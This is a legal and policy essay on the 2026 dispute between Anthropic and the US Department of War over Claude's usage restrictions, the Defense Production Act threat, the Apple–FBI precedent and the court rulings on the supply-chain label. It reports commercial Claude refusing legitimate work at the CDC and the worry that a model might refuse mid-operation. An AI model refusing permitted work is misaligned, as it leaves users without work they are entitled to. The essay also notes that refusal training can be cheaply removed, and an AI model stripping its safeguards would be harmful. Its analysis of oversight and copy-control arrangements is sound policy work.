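A developer can insist on containment terms only if it is free to turn the deal down. In February 2026 the US government threatened to take that freedom away from Anthropic, which had refused to let the Department of War use Claude for every lawful purpose.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not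 anticipated what AI can do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also offered more than once to help the Department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Department would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A defence official told reporters that the aim would be to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other.

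Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the Act allows that use.

The "all lawful uses" clause is a problem for containment. If Anthropic supplied a variant on those terms, the variant would not be limited to one purpose, and the Department could move it from translating documents to planning cyberattacks without outside approval. Anthropic could still try to restrict where the variant runs and who uses it.

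### Changing the contract or changing the model

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyses Hegseth's threat the day after he made it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but the analysis includes some strong arguments for the government.

The Act's most familiar power lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. Applied to Claude, this would give the Department the same product as everyone else, only sooner. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used these broader powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have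 hardly tested them.

Whether the government can order a variant depends partly on whether the company already sells it. Some federal agencies believe they can order products that a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws, and recently struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on that ground.

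An order to drop the contract's restrictions would be easier to defend than an order to retrain the model. The government can argue that Claude would keep the same weights and abilities and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. The regulations also let a company turn away a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

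A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government has one argument from the text, since the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But an order to retrain also raises a free-speech question. If a developer's decisions about what its model refuses are editorial choices, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to train the refusals away would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government would presumably answer that a model's behavior inside a weapons system is a product's function, not its maker's opinion.

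Rozenshtein's two cases correspond to a waiver and to a variant with changed weights. Switching off a classifier for one customer falls between them, because the weights stay the same but the company must run its service differently. Anthropic already does this for vetted users of Mythos 5, so it would have trouble arguing that the result is a new product.

Each variant a developer sells weakens its claim that it does not supply such variants. If Anthropic makes a variant for one agency, the next agency can order it as an existing product. A helpful-only model is a harder case because the developer has already trained it but does not supply it to customers. An order to hand it over would require no new work, but the regulation would still give the developer a reason to refuse, at least until the Commerce Department overrode it.

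Because the Act carries criminal penalties, a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. By then it might have delivered the weights, and winning the case later would not guarantee that every copy came back. (When Hegseth made the threat, the Act ran only until September 2026, so a later order would also depend on Congress having extended it.)

### The FBI's request to Apple

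Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's dispute with Apple. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for the phone that would prevent this erasure and let a computer try passcodes quickly.

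The government said Apple could keep the software contained. Apple would tie it to that phone's unique identifier, so that it would not run on any other phone. Apple could also install the software in its own building, give the FBI only remote access to the phone, and destroy the software afterwards.

Apple replied that the technique, once it existed, could unlock any number of phones. Criminals and foreign governments would try to steal the software if Apple kept it. Destroying it would mean writing it again for the next order, and Apple expected many more orders. The Manhattan district attorney alone had about 175 locked iPhones. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech, and that the government's legal basis, a general 1789 law on court orders, did not authorize such an order.

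No court settled the matter. In March the FBI got into the phone with an outsider's help, and the government dropped the case. In a ruling that bound no other court, a magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request about a different phone, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it.

### How Apple's arguments apply to a model

The government could make a stronger promise about confining the iPhone software than anyone could make about a model. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, and changing the phone identifier in the file would have invalidated the signature, so someone who stole the file could have used it only on the phone the FBI already had. A model's weights, however, can be run by anyone with enough suitable chips. A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to listed chips, but this doesn't help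 once somebody has extracted the decrypted weights.

Like Apple's software, a model variant can stay on the company's premises, as long as the developer runs it as a service. But the FBI needed Apple's software only once, to get the data on one phone. A military customer wants to use its variant every day, often on a network the developer can't enter, and may not accept depending on the developer for as long as it uses the variant.

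Apple's warning about reuse applies more strongly to a model. To unlock a second phone, Apple would have had to sign a new file, and a different type of phone might have needed different software. A model variant needs no such changes, so one office can use it to analyse malware and another can use the same weights to plan an intrusion.

Apple was probably right to expect further demands, too. James Comey, then the FBI's director, conceded to Congress that a ruling against Apple could set a precedent. Government use of Claude has also spread, without compulsion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government, two months after announcing it for national security customers. The court may have used "Claude Gov" loosely to mean Anthropic's government products, since Anthropic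 had limited Claude Gov to people working in classified environments.

An AI developer would have a weaker case than a phone maker for objecting that the order requires too much work, since Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. The developer would do better to rely on the free-speech argument, because training a model to hold certain values is closer to expression than removing a limit on passcode guesses.

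The largest difference is that the FBI needed Apple, because only Apple could sign the software, while a government that holds a model's weights can remove the refusals itself. It can also do this to an open-weight model without asking anybody. It needs to compel a developer mainly when the developer has the only copy of the weights, or when the variant requires skills that only the developer can train. Once the developer has delivered the weights, a contractual ban on further training matters more than the developer's right to refuse to do the training.

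In both disputes, the government got what it wanted elsewhere before the courts decided whether it could compel the company. The FBI paid for another way into the phone, and the Department amended its contract with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic.

### Two courts on the supply-chain label

Hegseth's label rested on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin held that the law in that case was aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

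The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by two votes to one on 25 September under a more broadly worded law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had ample support for seeing a security risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

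| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
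| Winner | Anthropic | The government |

The different wording explains much of the disagreement about the label, but not the disagreement about free speech. The majority, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that the Department kept working with Anthropic through years of advocacy and acted only when talks failed. Lin relied on the hostile language in the announcements and on the talks that continued afterwards. The dates alone are not enough to show which reading is right, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement.

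Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals case and would have limited the law to subversive or deceptive conduct. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's win in California did not lift the label that the appeals court upheld. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* therefore advises defence contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek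 (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no news of a decision.

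Meanwhile the Department has been removing Claude. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered all components to take Anthropic's products off their systems within 180 days. An office that has stopped using Claude could still have the model's weights in a backup.

### The supplier's control as a security risk

A developer that can monitor, update or stop a variant can help to contain it, but the appeals ruling makes that control legally risky. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the government could now label a software company a supply chain risk for being able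 to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A developer that held part of a decryption key would have a similar power.

In practice the risk is probably smaller. The secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Department has also accepted classifiers that OpenAI says it runs and updates itself. OpenAI had agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes and Anthropic had not, which suggests that the Department objected mainly to a supplier enforcing its own limits on military use. A developer that asked only to control copying would concern the Department less, though the law's wording might still cover that developer.

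The government has a serious case for independence from its suppliers. A commander cannot plan an operation around a model that might refuse halfway through, and commercial Claude had already refused legitimate work at the Centers for Disease Control. Michael, the Department's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. His account may be slanted, since he was negotiating against Anthropic. But if it is roughly right, the Department had good reason to reject that arrangement for use in combat.

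Testing does not fully answer the concern, because a model can pass every test and still refuse in a situation nobody tried. The majority worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the appeals case, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about the uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can replace a president but not the head of an AI company.

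These are good reasons to deny a supplier a veto over operations, but much weaker reasons to keep everyone outside the Department from knowing how many copies of a variant exist, because counting copies does not interrupt a mission. If the Department is completely independent of its suppliers, its promise to keep a variant at one site depends on its own discipline.

### Control over copies without control over missions

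The developer and the agency might both accept an arrangement that gives the developer no say over operations but some control over copying. For example, the developer, the agency and an independent office could each hold one share of the decryption key, with any two shares enough to use it. The developer could not then block an operation alone, and the agency could not open a second site alone.

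The office would have to be independent in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, might be a safer choice than a department's inspector general. Inspectors general investigate their departments from within, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

The agency will also want to be able to restart the variant in an emergency without calling anyone. It could keep a spare share in a sealed, numbered container and, if it opened the container, explain why to the office afterwards. This arrangement would no longer prevent an unauthorised installation, but it would make one hard to hide, and a military customer is more likely to accept it.

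Inspectors with security clearances could check the logs, count the copies and watch the agency destroy old versions. They would not need to read the analysts' questions and would have no power to stop the model. OpenAI says it already has cleared engineers working with the Department, so secrecy does not rule out inspections. The inspectors should work for neither the developer nor the agency, since each has a reason to distrust the other's staff.

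The developer could also promise never to withdraw a version it has delivered, whatever the agency uses it for. If the inspectors found an unauthorised copy, the developer could withhold the next version until the agency had deleted the copy. Models improve so quickly that the delay would be a real penalty, but it would not interrupt an operation under way. The developer could reduce the fear of hidden restrictions by listing the refusals it had trained into each version and letting the Department test them before accepting that version.

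A government willing to use the Defense Production Act could try to remove all these terms from the contract. Congress could prevent that by requiring agencies to keep an inventory of their variants and report each new installation. Rozenshtein argues that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. A rule about copies should be easier to pass than one about autonomous weapons, because it would not forbid any mission.
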